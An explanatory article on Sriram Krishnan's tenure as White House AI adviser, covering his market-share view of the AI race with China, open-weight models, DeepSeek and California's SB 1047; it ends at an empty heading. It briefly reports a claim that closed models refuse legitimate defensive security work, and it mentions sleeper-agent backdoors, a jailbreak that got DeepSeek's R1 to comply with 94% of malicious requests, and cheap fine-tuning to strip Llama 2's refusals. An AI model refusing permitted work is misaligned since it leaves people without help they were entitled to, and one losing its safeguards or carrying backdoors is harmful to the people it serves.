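# Sriram Krishnan as White House AI adviser: his positions on open-weight models and AI exports

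## Who is Sriram Krishnan, and why was his appointment disputed?

Sriram Krishnan, an American technology executive and investor born in India in 1984, was the White House's senior policy advisor on artificial intelligence from January 2025 to 30 June 2026. In that post he argued that the United States wins the AI race with China if most of the world uses American chips, models and applications. He therefore wanted American developers to release strong models that anyone can download, so that users abroad do not settle on Chinese ones, and he wanted the government to help American companies sell their AI technology to other countries.

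The AI stack is the layers needed to deliver AI, from chips through data centres and cloud services to models and the applications built on them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. Krishnan calls such models "open source". Users can access a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed cloud. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes, and companies count and price usage in tokens. A country can lead in one layer of the stack and trail in another. For example, a bank in Nairobi could run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips.

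### From Microsoft to Andreessen Horowitz

Krishnan came to the United States in 2007 to work for Microsoft and spent about six years there, mostly on the cloud-computing service Windows Azure, according to Axios' *What to know about Sriram Krishnan, whose AI appointment sparked MAGA outrage* (2024). He then held senior product jobs at Facebook, Snap, Yahoo and Twitter. The Milken Institute's speaker biography, *Sriram Krishnan*, highlights his work on Twitter's home timeline and Facebook's Audience Network, which places advertisements in other companies' apps. His work was on products rather than AI research. Much of it involved platforms, which gain value as more outside developers and customers depend on them, and that background helps explain why he later treated AI as a contest for users.

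In 2021 Krishnan became a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm helped finance Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022, and Krishnan joined the small group that helped Musk reorganise the company. David Sacks, the investor who later recruited Krishnan to the White House, was also in the group. From 2023 Krishnan ran the firm's London office, its first outside the United States. His Milken Institute biography describes the office's focus as AI and crypto, while a 2024 Axios profile mentioned only early-stage crypto investments.

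The firm had publicly supported open models before he entered government. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay that governments should let open-source AI spread freely and compete with the large AI companies. For the 2024 elections, Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to Right for America, a political committee aligned with Donald Trump, and $12.5 million to Fairshake, a committee funded by the crypto industry. These figures come from *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks the movement of people between industry and government.

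### The office and the AI Action Plan

Trump announced the appointment on 22 December 2024, together with several others. Krishnan was to "help shape and coordinate" AI policy across the government and work closely with Sacks, whom Trump had named "White House A.I. & Crypto Czar" earlier that month. In his *Statement by President-elect Donald J. Trump*, Trump (2024) gave Sacks the job of guiding the administration's policy in both fields. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that Krishnan would work at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, and that Trump would nominate Michael Kratsios, a technology official from his first term, to direct it.

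Krishnan's job was to advise, draft and negotiate. He could not issue a regulation or grant an export licence. Those powers lie with departments, above all the Commerce Department, and executive orders need the president's signature. For example, when the administration imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, Krishnan's last month in office, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported.

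He still had considerable influence. The same article calls Sacks and Krishnan "key architects" of the administration's AI agenda. Brady (2026), in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*, describes him as instrumental in writing the December 2025 executive order against state regulation of AI. He travelled with American delegations to AI summits in Paris and India and joined negotiations in the Gulf. He was also on the team that helped get Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models for security testing, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*. That work is slightly at odds with his reputation as an opponent of oversight, though the companies gave access voluntarily.

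The document most closely tied to his name is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's national AI strategy. It has three parts:

- accelerating AI innovation, which includes removing regulation and encouraging open-weight models;
- building American AI infrastructure, meaning data centres, chip factories and the energy to run them;
- leading in international AI diplomacy and security, which includes exporting American AI to allies.

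Krishnan gave his own version at a Politico conference in September 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project's summary. He said the United States must be able to build the data centres and power supply, its companies must have the "capacity and resources" to produce the leading models, and the world must use American technology instead of Chinese. The plan recommends actions to federal agencies but is not a law, and most of its proposals depend on others to carry them out.

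Accounts differ on whether to call Krishnan the plan's author. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, who was then acting as national security adviser as well as secretary of state, signed the plan, but Krishnan did not. NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026) reports that when he announced his departure, he listed helping to "architect" and publish the plan among his proudest achievements. The Milken Institute biography calls him "a key architect", while the Revolving Door Project says only that he was involved in the drafting. "Drafter" fits all of these accounts. It is harder to say how much of the text is his own, and a sentence in the plan is not by itself evidence of what he thinks.

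### The immigration backlash

The first dispute over Krishnan began within days of the announcement and was about immigration, with very little connection to AI. In November 2024 he had written on X that "anything to remove country caps for green cards / unlock skilled immigration" would be "huge", and The Hill quoted the post when the dispute began. A green card gives a foreigner permanent residence. American law limits both the number of employment-based green cards each year and the share that can go to people born in any one country, whatever its population. Indians therefore wait far longer than most applicants. Removing the country caps would change the order of the queue but not the total number of green cards. The phrase "unlock skilled immigration" is vaguer, and a reader could fairly take it as a wish to admit more people.

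Laura Loomer, a far-right activist and Trump ally, called the appointment "deeply disturbing", as New Lines Magazine recounts, and claimed that Krishnan wanted to remove all restrictions on green cards, to the detriment of American science and engineering students. *Divisions are forming among Trump supporters after Elon Musk sparks a debate* (Price, 2024) reports that she also called his stance "not America First policy" and accused the technology executives around Trump of being there to enrich themselves.

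Some of the attacks were plainly about ethnicity. In a post quoted by TheWrap, Loomer wrote that "white Europeans", not "third-world invaders from India", had built the country. Another user asked whether anyone had voted "for this Indian to run America", according to ThePrint's *Ro Khanna defends Indian-origin Sriram Krishnan's appointment as Trump's AI advisor*.

Sacks answered the factual charges one at a time, as Jayaraman recounts in *President-elect Trump's Tech Appointment Ignites Debate on Immigration, Culture, and Innovation*. He said that Krishnan had written about country caps, not all limits, and that Indian applicants faced an eleven-year wait while applicants from many other countries faced none. He also said that the Sriram Krishnan who had supported Kamala Harris's campaign was a different man with the same name, at a different venture firm. Krishnan would work on AI policy,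 Sacks said, and "He will have no influence over U.S. immigration policy." Sacks exaggerated when he said Krishnan had been a citizen "for a decade", because Krishnan was naturalised in 2016.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, defended Krishnan. He asked why the people attacking an Indian-born adviser did not say the same of the South African-born Musk, and called Krishnan's rise "American exceptionalism". Khanna was not neutral, because Krishnan had donated to him. Loomer had pointed out the donations, and Khanna replied that he was proud of the support.

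Musk and the entrepreneur Vivek Ramaswamy defended hiring foreign engineers, and the argument widened from Krishnan's appointment to the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that critics say undercuts Americans. On 28 December Trump called the H-1B "a great program", although he had promised in 2016 to end it, as Axios' *Trump sides with Musk in H-1B fight* (2024) noted. TheWrap wrote at the time that Krishnan was believed to favour lifting the cap on H-1B applications. This seems to confuse H-1B visas with green cards, since Axios found that he had not specifically commented on H-1B visas, and his November post mentions only green cards.

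Trump kept the appointment. Sacks's point about the job was sound as far as it went, but AI companies depend on foreign engineers, so AI policy and immigration were never wholly separate. The row brought little scrutiny of Krishnan's views on AI. One group that did consider the appointment from that side, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, welcomed him. In its *CAIP Statement on Michael Kratsios and Sriram Krishnan* (2024), it praised him as a knowledgeable technologist and took the appointments as a sign of "an even-handed approach". Fourteen months later, at the 2026 summit in India, he urged the European Union to focus less on governance and "doomerism".

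### The conflict-of-interest objection

Watchdogs and some journalists worried instead about Krishnan's closeness to the industry whose policy he was shaping. The day after the inauguration, Garfinkle (2025) called the new administration "the Andreessen Horowitz White House in some ways" in *The cast of tech characters who will be key*. She was referring to Krishnan and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the firm and Trump's choice to run the federal personnel office, and mentioned reports that Andreessen was helping to recruit staff behind the scenes.

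The Revolving Door Project made the fullest case against him in a profile published in August 2026, two months after he left. The series title, which includes the words "AI Villains", makes the group's opposition clear. The profile relies on publicly known facts about his employers, the founders' donations, and the policies he then worked on. He helped write an order against state AI laws and praised it for protecting companies from "onerous" rules. He defended chip exports partly by arguing that they raise American companies' revenue. He also repeated Sacks's advice that the government should "let them cook", meaning leave technology companies alone.

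Together, these points make a reasonable argument that the policy reflected the industry's outlook. They do not amount to misconduct, and the profile does not allege any. Federal law requires officials to stay out of matters that affect their own finances unless they sell the holdings concerned or obtain a waiver. No specific breach has been shown. To show one, a critic would need to name an investment that Krishnan kept and a decision of his that affected it. In December 2024 ThePrint described him as a personal investor in more than two dozen companies, including SpaceX, Figma and Scale AI. Scale AI prepares training data for AI developers, which clearly overlaps with his job. But a list from before he took office does not show what he owned afterwards, and the Revolving Door Project cites neither a financial disclosure nor a waiver.

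Sacks, not Krishnan, was the subject of a complaint about investments in AI. Michigan Public (2025) carried a report that Sacks had sold some technology holdings but that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in companies with ties to AI. Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called Sacks's waivers "sham ethics waivers". Krishnan's position differed in at least one respect because he had announced in November 2024, before Trump offered him the job, that he would leave Andreessen Horowitz.

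Krishnan's work at a venture firm that promotes open models and light regulation is also weaker evidence than it seems that the firm shaped his views. Someone who already held those views would likely be comfortable working there. His positions do not all serve a venture firm equally well, either. The first company to gain from chip exports, for example, is Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips.

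### Departure and the new fund

Krishnan announced on 6 June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He wrote of building institutions to help America and its allies with energy, data centres and access to AI. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, took this to mean an outside institution focused on AI policy. Sacks, who had left day-to-day work at the White House in March, said Krishnan would remain an "outside adviser" to the administration.

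In October 2026 The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* reported, citing three people familiar with the plans, that Krishnan was seeking about $500 million for a fund to invest in growth- and later-stage AI companies. A longer account on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026), adds that he would be the sole general partner. The fund would favour American companies in national security and cybersecurity, and would look for businesses suited to partnership with the government. It was still in preparation and had announced no investments. The 金融界 article also links his exit to the shock that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model gave to the administration's light-touch policy in April, though Krishnan has not offered that explanation himself.

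To his critics, the fund completes a pattern in which an investor enters government, helps write policy for an industry, and then leaves to raise money to invest in it. They can point to a prospective backer who told reporters that Krishnan's policymaking experience would be valuable to companies facing complex regulation. The promise that he would keep advising the administration adds to the concern, because an outside adviser with a fund could have a financial stake in his advice.

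His defenders can answer that he has returned to his earlier work. The three sources say he was considering his own fund before he decided to join the administration, so government service may have delayed the plan rather than prompted it. Backing American AI companies is also consistent with his having meant what he said about the race with China. The fund's first investments, and whether he advises the White House on matters that affect them, will be better evidence than the fund-raising.

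## What did he mean by winning the AI race on market share?

Krishnan defined victory over China the same way at two Washington conferences, run by Politico and Axios, on 16 and 17 September 2025. At the first, he said American chips and models must be "the ones that the world uses", as Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) reported. At the second, he said that the race covers the whole AI stack and that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China*.

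Sacks used the same measure. He said America will have won if the American stack has, say, 80% of the world market in five years, and lost if a Chinese stack does. His examples of the Chinese stack were Huawei chips and DeepSeek models. He didn't say what a result in between would mean, or what happens if the chips come from one country and the models from the other.

Outsiders could in principle check a market share, unlike most claims about an AI race. Under this definition, almost any foreign sale also counts as a gain, even a sale to the rival. Whitford (2025) reported in *Sending AI chips to China gives US key market share* that Krishnan's "very simple" reason for allowing some chip exports to China was that they would raise the American share.

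Krishnan looked to tokens as a measure of market share. In May 2025 he said on the technology talk show TBPN (2025) that "the game is all about inference", meaning running trained models rather than training new ones. He called data centres "token factories" and noted that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had recently cited the number of tokens generated as a metric. He added that he wasn't sure this was the administration's official view. By September he was suggesting token counts as one way to calculate national shares. Axios called the idea aspirational because Chinese use in particular is hard to count.

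### Why he expected customers to stay

A share of this year's sales is worth much more if it lasts. Krishnan's fullest argument that it would last comes from the TBPN interview, which he gave days after the United States signed an AI partnership with the United Arab Emirates. It runs roughly like this:

1. A country buys a large number of American chips and builds data centres around them, with networking, power supply and racks to suit.
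2. Engineers optimise models for that hardware.
3. Developers tune applications to those models and that infrastructure.
4. Other developers, local and foreign, build further products that call the same models.
5. After four or five years each part depends on the others, so the cost of switching to a Chinese supplier is very high.

By then, he said, "it's going to be really hard to change away". Elsewhere in the interview, he described the buyers as "hooked on American AI".

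His model for this was Microsoft, his first American employer. Companies wrote programs for Windows because customers had Windows, and customers stayed because their programs and Office files were there. But the lock-in was in only one layer, since a Windows user could replace a Dell computer with a Hewlett-Packard one and hardly notice. The comparison therefore leaves open which layer of the AI stack will lock users in as Windows did, and whether an American company will own it.

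One of the hosts also drew a comparison with 5G mobile networks. Huawei sold 5G equipment to operators in much of the world, and governments that later wanted it out faced the cost of replacing installed networks. Krishnan said the parallel came up "probably every single day" in his work. One large difference, in his view, was that American companies led in AI from the start.

The chain is weakest between steps 1 and 2. Krishnan said the choice of model didn't matter as long as it was American, but a buyer of American chips can run a Chinese open-weight model on them.

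### Testing the lock-in

The TBPN host raised much the same problem. Customers find it hard to leave Nvidia, he said, because so much of their code relies on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Even AMD, Nvidia's American competitor, can't easily replace it. Yet software developers were swapping language models "every two seconds". Krishnan granted that "theoretically there could be an API which lets you switch over". An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and switching between models with similar APIs may take a few lines of code. Krishnan relied instead on the argument about accumulated investment, which applies better to data centres than to apps.

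For chips, the evidence mostly supports him. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, who founded the chip research firm, argues that the biggest gains in AI come from designing the model, the low-level code and the chip together. DeepSeek shaped the "experts" in its model (sub-networks, only some of which work on any given token) to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the model runs poorly on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Patel thinks CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, was never really the barrier to switching chips. If he is right, many engineering choices tie a model to a chip, and they are hard to undo for an existing model, though a developer can choose differently for the next one.

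But DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and its dependence on Nvidia did not make its users dependent on American models.

Users move quickly between AI models. The best evidence on chatbots comes from *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND that tracked visits to chatbot websites. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in two months, then fell to about 7% by August. Visits to American services kept growing throughout, so many people seem to have tried DeepSeek alongside the services they already used. Wang and Siler-Evans warn that the benefits of incumbency "are not yet cemented".

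Developers show a similar pattern on OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to hundreds of models through a single connection. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) found that a capable new open-weight model could win significant use there within weeks. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, went from nothing to substantial traffic in one quarter. The paper attributes this to "low switching friction". OpenRouter's users are partly self-selected, though, since a developer who never intends to change models has little reason to use it.

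The same study also gives Krishnan's side some support. Some early users of a model stay with it far longer than later users do, apparently because it was the first to fit a job they needed done. But this kind of loyalty has nothing to do with the chips the model runs on.

A large chip sale probably secures several years of chip share, but American developers have to keep winning model share with each release.

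### Share of what?

"Market share" has no single value, because a chip and the model running on it can come from different countries. As a hypothetical example, suppose the world uses 100 units of tokens, and tokens from closed models cost ten times as much as the rest.

| Models and chips (invented figures) | Tokens | Price per unit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| American closed models on American chips | 40 | 10 | 400 |
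| American open-weight models on American chips | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Chinese open-weight models on American chips | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Chinese models on Chinese chips | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 460 |

American chips produce 80% of the 100 units, while American models account for only 50%. Of the 460 that customers pay for models, 410 goes to American ones, or about 89%. By Sacks's 80% test, America has won on chips and model revenue but is 30 percentage points short on model use.

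If half of the closed-model use then moves to Chinese open-weight models on the same American chips, the chip share stays at 80%, and an official watching chip sales would see no change. The American share of model tokens drops to 30%, while the American share of model revenue drops only to 75%.

Another drawback of counting tokens is that they measure output rather than usefulness. Many recent models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Aubakirova and colleagues count that text along with the answer. A model that needs 5,000 tokens to fix a bug therefore gets ten times the share of one that needs 500. *From the Petrodollar to the Tokendollar*, a proposal by the Washington think tank CSIS for trading tokens in dollars, faces the same problem and calls for metrics that "price verified AI work rather than raw output". There is not yet an agreed way to do that across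 countries.

### What the usage figures show

American services received about 93% of visits to chatbot websites in August 2025, the latest month in RAND's count. Wang and Siler-Evans used Similarweb's estimates of visits to seven American and thirteen Chinese services in 135 countries. Total visits more than tripled between April 2024 and August 2025, to nearly 8.2 billion a month. Chinese services did best in developing countries and in countries with close ties to Beijing, and received more than 20% of visits in eleven countries.

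The method has big gaps because it leaves out phone apps, use through APIs, and models that people run on their own machines. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, got roughly 85% of its revenue from APIs. Wang and Siler-Evans acknowledge that leaving out local use probably understates the Chinese share, since many leading Chinese models are open-weight while most leading American ones are closed.

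OpenRouter's figures are much less favourable to Washington. Aubakirova and colleagues analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens, without seeing the text of any request. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13% of weekly tokens between November 2024 and November 2025. Their share started as low as 1.2% and came close to 30% in some weeks. Closed models from outside China averaged 70%. The study gives no separate American share because it sorts models only into Chinese and "rest of world", which includes France's Mistral.

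Employees of OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz wrote the study. Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's old firm, campaigns for government support of American open-weight models. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, by the firm's policy staff (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), overstates the result by saying that Chinese open models reached as much as 30% "of all AI usage" in some weeks. That figure is a peak on one platform, and it excludes people who use ChatGPT's app on their phones.

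Since then the Chinese share on OpenRouter has risen steeply. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) put it above 50% by June 2026, and *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026) put it above 60% that summer. These figures are rough. Sacra's total for the platform works out at nearly 60 trillion tokens a week, while Minevich gives only "more than 20 trillion". Sacra's starting point of about 2% in mid-2025 also looks low beside the study's 13% average for the year. But the upward trend isn't in doubt, and download counts support it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models passed American ones in downloads in the summer of 2025.

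Sacra's data also support the invented example. OpenRouter takes a flat fee of around 5% of what customers spend, and its income per token fell by about 60% as customers moved to cheaper models. Chinese developers' token volume was growing much faster than their revenue.

The administration preferred to count users. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the India summit in February 2026 that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them lived outside the United States (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). That number is impressive, but calculating market share would also require a comparable figure for Chinese platforms.

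None of these comes close to a world count of tokens, which would require internal figures from OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and other companies, plus an estimate of usage by everyone who runs a downloaded model privately. In all of this data, a token from a Chinese model counts as Chinese, whether an Nvidia or a Huawei chip produced it.

### If capability decides the race

Many people in AI think the race will be won by whoever first builds systems far more capable than anyone else's, not by whoever sells the most. Such systems could speed up science, including AI research, and find weaknesses in an opponent's computer networks, so a country that had them first might keep extending its lead. On this view, sales would still help pay for the work, but a sale that made a rival more capable would set the country back, however much market share it added.

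Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar argument at the same Axios event. He said that America's lead in chips may be its only remaining advantage and that selling chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). He also argued that the sales fail by Krishnan's own measure, market share, because better chips lead to better Chinese models, which then take customers from American ones. Amodei has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with those models.

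Ironically, Krishnan's measure of winning is much closer to the strategy JPMorganChase attributes to China than to the one it attributes to the United States. In the bank's analysis, the United States is betting that a country wins at AI through frontier capability, while China is betting on deployment at scale, with "good enough" open models and exports of whole technology stacks.

He replies that wide use is itself a source of power. It brings revenue to American companies, and he told TBPN that it "forms a shield" against allies adopting Chinese technology. Wang and Siler-Evans give a fuller list of reasons to care about use: revenue to cover the huge fixed costs of development, protection from foreign surveillance, influence over technical standards, and varied data for training later models. The revenue point partly reconciles the two camps, because revenue from wide use can help fund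 expensive frontier models.

But these benefits depend on different measures of market share. Revenue depends on spending, where closed American models do well. Training data goes to whoever operates the service, so a developer learns little from a model that people download and run themselves. Influence over standards depends more on which models developers build with, so a free Chinese model counts as much as an expensive American one. The United States could keep most of the revenue and still lose much of its influence over standards, and a single market-share figure wouldn't show this.

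By the time he left government, Krishnan had loosened his own test. On the podcast Law, disrupted, recorded on 28 July 2026, the lawyer John Quinn asked him whether America was still ahead. Krishnan asked which models Quinn and his clients used and which AI companies had the most capital, and called this "a little bit of a scoreboard". Quinn named Claude and OpenAI, then pointed out that American companies were turning to Chinese models because they cost less. Krishnan said that America was "absolutely in the lead" but that the lead was small. Neither question involved counting tokens. Chinese models held the top five places that month on OpenRouter, which does count them.

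## What did he say about DeepSeek and open-weight models?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the method a few months earlier in a closed model called o1. R1 came close to matching o1, and DeepSeek published its research and let anyone download the weights. Its free chatbot app soon topped the App Store charts.

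On 26 January, Marc Andreessen, until recently Krishnan's boss, called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" in a post that Fortune (2025) quoted. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% the next day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many chips. Trump's press secretary said that Trump saw R1 as a "wake-up call" and that the National Security Council was looking into the security implications, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). Most people in Washington had assumed that the United States was comfortably ahead in AI.

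In Law Disrupted's *Inside White House AI Policy*, an interview he gave after leaving office, Krishnan recalled entering the White House on a guest pass to brief officials on R1 a few hours before he took the oath. He said officials "all the way to the Oval Office" wanted to know what the model was, why it was doing so well, and whether the Chinese could really build such things cheaply. Campbell (2025) tells much the same story in *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year*. In the magazine's words, Krishnan felt "both vindicated and alarmed", since he had spent the previous year urging people to take the race with China seriously. The article quotes Dean Ball, who also worked on the AI Action Plan, as calling DeepSeek "a wake-up call that we needed".

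### How cheap, and how close?

Most of the alarm came from a figure of $5.6 million, DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of renting chips for the final training run of V3, the model from which it made R1. The figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, so it is not DeepSeek's total spending on the model. Andreessen Horowitz conceded in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* that the true spending was hard to confirm.

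Even so, V3 seems to have been unusually cheap to train. In testimony to a House committee for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Fist (2025) compared it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of similar ability that finished training about eight months earlier. He estimated that training Claude would have taken 20,000 of DeepSeek's chips for three months, while V3 needed about 2,000. He also pointed out that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold every year across the industry, which works out to about 2.5-fold over eight months. If the outside estimate for Claude is right, DeepSeek cut the cost about tenfold, four times the reduction expected from the trend.

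Some of the saving may have come from American work. Nolan (2025) reported in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* that Sacks said OpenAI had evidence of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If Sacks was right, OpenAI had already paid for some of the work that made DeepSeek's model good.

Krishnan concluded that the American lead was real but smaller than people had thought. He said R1 was for a while the only competitive reasoning model apart from o1, according to TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025), a summary of his May 2025 interview. His description is a little generous to DeepSeek, since Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024.

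Fist rejected the Sputnik comparison because the Soviet satellite did something no American satellite had done, whereas DeepSeek was about eight months behind and relied on Nvidia chips and American research. But eight months is not long, and R1 came out only about four months after the first public version of o1, so Fist and Krishnan disagree less than their language suggests.

### The case for an American open model

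Krishnan's argument in 2025 was mainly about values. TBPN Digest reports that he wanted an American open model to decisively beat the alternatives that come with the Chinese government's values and censorship. DeepSeek's chatbot tends to suppress some topics and repeat Beijing's attacks on its critics, as Fist told Congress. If a school in Jakarta builds a history tutor on such a model, its pupils may get the Chinese government's account of events without knowing which model they are using.

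This worry is weaker for open models than for an app, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 with much of the censorship trained out. But most developers won't do this, so the censorship in the original model still matters.

By July 2026 he had a fuller case, which he set out on Law Disrupted four weeks after leaving the White House. Companies want the best closed models for the hardest work, he said, but for much of the rest they want something else:

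- control, because they can run the model on their own machines and no supplier can withdraw it;
- customisation, because they can fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data;
- lower cost, because they avoid what he called "frontier token margins";
- security, because they can examine the model and adapt it to their needs.

He added that closed models sometimes refuse legitimate defensive security work, which a company can adapt an open model to do.

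Control, customisation and low cost are good reasons to want an open model, but a company that downloads a Chinese model gets them too. The case for an American model in particular is based on censorship, trust and the competition for market share.

Being able to inspect a model's weights is less of a safeguard than Krishnan implied. Programmers can read the source code of ordinary software, but a model's weights are billions of numbers whose meaning researchers only partly understand. Fist warned that developers can plant backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only under chosen conditions) and that there is no good way to detect them. He cited an Anthropic experiment with "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a certain date. The risk of backdoors is an argument for American models over Chinese ones, at least for American users.

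American developers have been slow to release the kind of open models Krishnan wanted. In 2025 he was rooting for Meta's Llama and for a model that OpenAI was preparing, according to TBPN Digest. OpenAI released its model, gpt-oss, that August. In July 2026 he cited Nvidia's Nemotron, Google's Gemma and a model from the start-up Thinking Machines as good American open models, but not Llama or gpt-oss. He also hoped for one from another start-up, Reflection. He thought the American models were near the Chinese ones "but probably not ahead".

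The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, counted about 20 labs releasing high-quality models in each country in November 2025. But many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences, which limited their use.

Downloads also shifted quickly. In April 2025, Fist wrote that DeepSeek's models had more than 12 million downloads and Meta's had 24 million. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese open models as a group overtook American ones in downloads that summer. Fist thought early choices could last because large organisations take a long time to approve new software.

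### What the Action Plan offered

The AI Action Plan makes several of the points about open models that Krishnan later made himself. The plan says start-ups can use open models without depending on one supplier, and businesses and governments can use them on data too sensitive to send outside the organization. It adds that academic researchers need access to weights, and that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards.

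The section makes modest recommendations that federal agencies make it easier for start-ups and academics to buy computing time, expand a shared research computing programme called the National AI Research Resource, and encourage small businesses to adopt open models. Developers can still choose whether to release their weights. The section doesn't commit the government to paying for a leading open model, and it doesn't include the cash prizes for open models that Fist had proposed to Congress in April.

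Some funding followed in August 2025, when the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit, to build open models for scientific research. That is a substantial grant for academic work, but small compared with the $26 billion Nvidia has since said it will spend on open-weight models over five years.

The plan also directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing office in the Commerce Department, to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and official talking points. In its evaluation of DeepSeek, published that September, the office found that the company's models performed worse than American ones, repeated more of Beijing's narratives, and were much easier to misuse. When the office used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure R1 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious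 requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

### The case against releasing weights

A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix the model, limit who has access, or turn it off. Once it has published the weights, it can't do any of these things to the copies on other people's machines, even if the model turns out a year later to be good at helping someone make a pathogen.

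Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. In 2023, Lermen and colleagues did this to the largest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 with one GPU and less than $200, far less than Meta had spent training the model to refuse.

Rivals can also use the weights. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on an early Llama model, which would count as American market share by Krishnan's measure. Meta's licence forbade military use but did not prevent it, though the tool was probably not very good.

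Models that are good at hacking are the hardest case for Krishnan's position on open weights. On Law Disrupted, he defended the administration's response to Anthropic's Mythos. He argued that the people who protect power plants and banks should see such a model a few days before attackers do, and noted that the public received a different version, Fable, with safeguards. An open-weight developer could also give the government a few days of early access, but it could not then offer the public a safe version and keep the dangerous one back, because users could strip out the safeguards. Krishnan wants open models near the frontier and also wants restricted access to the most dangerous abilities of frontier models, and at some level of capability he will have to choose between them.

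His general reply is that the best way to handle such risks is "more technology, more innovation". That is reasonable if defenders benefit from new models faster than attackers do. This may often be true in software, since a defender can find a flaw and repair it everywhere. His argument is less persuasive for biological weapons, where someone has to make and distribute a vaccine.

Fist gave a better answer in his testimony, although he was discussing safety tests before release, not Krishnan's position. Developers around the world quickly publish open models with new capabilities, so checking American models will not by itself stop dangerous abilities from spreading. He proposed that American firms use their early access to find and fix weaknesses before those abilities become common. This implies that withholding an American model protects very little if an equally capable Chinese one is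 already available.

How much this helps Krishnan's case depends on whether American or Chinese open models are ahead. He says the American ones are level or slightly behind, and as long as that is true, each new American release adds little danger. But he wants American models to lead, and if they do, the next release will give everyone, including China, something they could not already download.

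### Did California try to ban open models?

Krishnan's example of bad regulation was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. He told Law Disrupted that it "essentially tried to ban open source across the country". He said that if Governor Gavin Newsom had not vetoed it, open models would have been "de facto illegal", because chief executives would have faced personal criminal liability for what happened.

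The claim about criminal liability is wrong for the bill that reached Newsom. An earlier version required a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Legislators removed this in August 2024 and left civil penalties, which the state attorney general could seek. Even in the earlier version, the crime would have been lying to the state, not releasing a model that someone else misused.

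The bill's final text did not ban open models either. It initially applied only to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. By the estimate Fist used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.65 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold, and V3 took about a tenth as many as Claude. The bill would not have applied to DeepSeek's V3 or R1.

Krishnan's argument is stronger for larger models. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that a covered model would not cause or materially enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The duty extended to modified versions, unless someone else had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. A company that publishes weights can't supervise what strangers do with them, so a cautious lawyer might well have advised against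 releasing the largest models. Legislators had addressed a related complaint by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

"Discouraged the release of the very largest open models" would have been a fair criticism, and a serious one given how much he wants such models to exist.

### The dispute of July 2026

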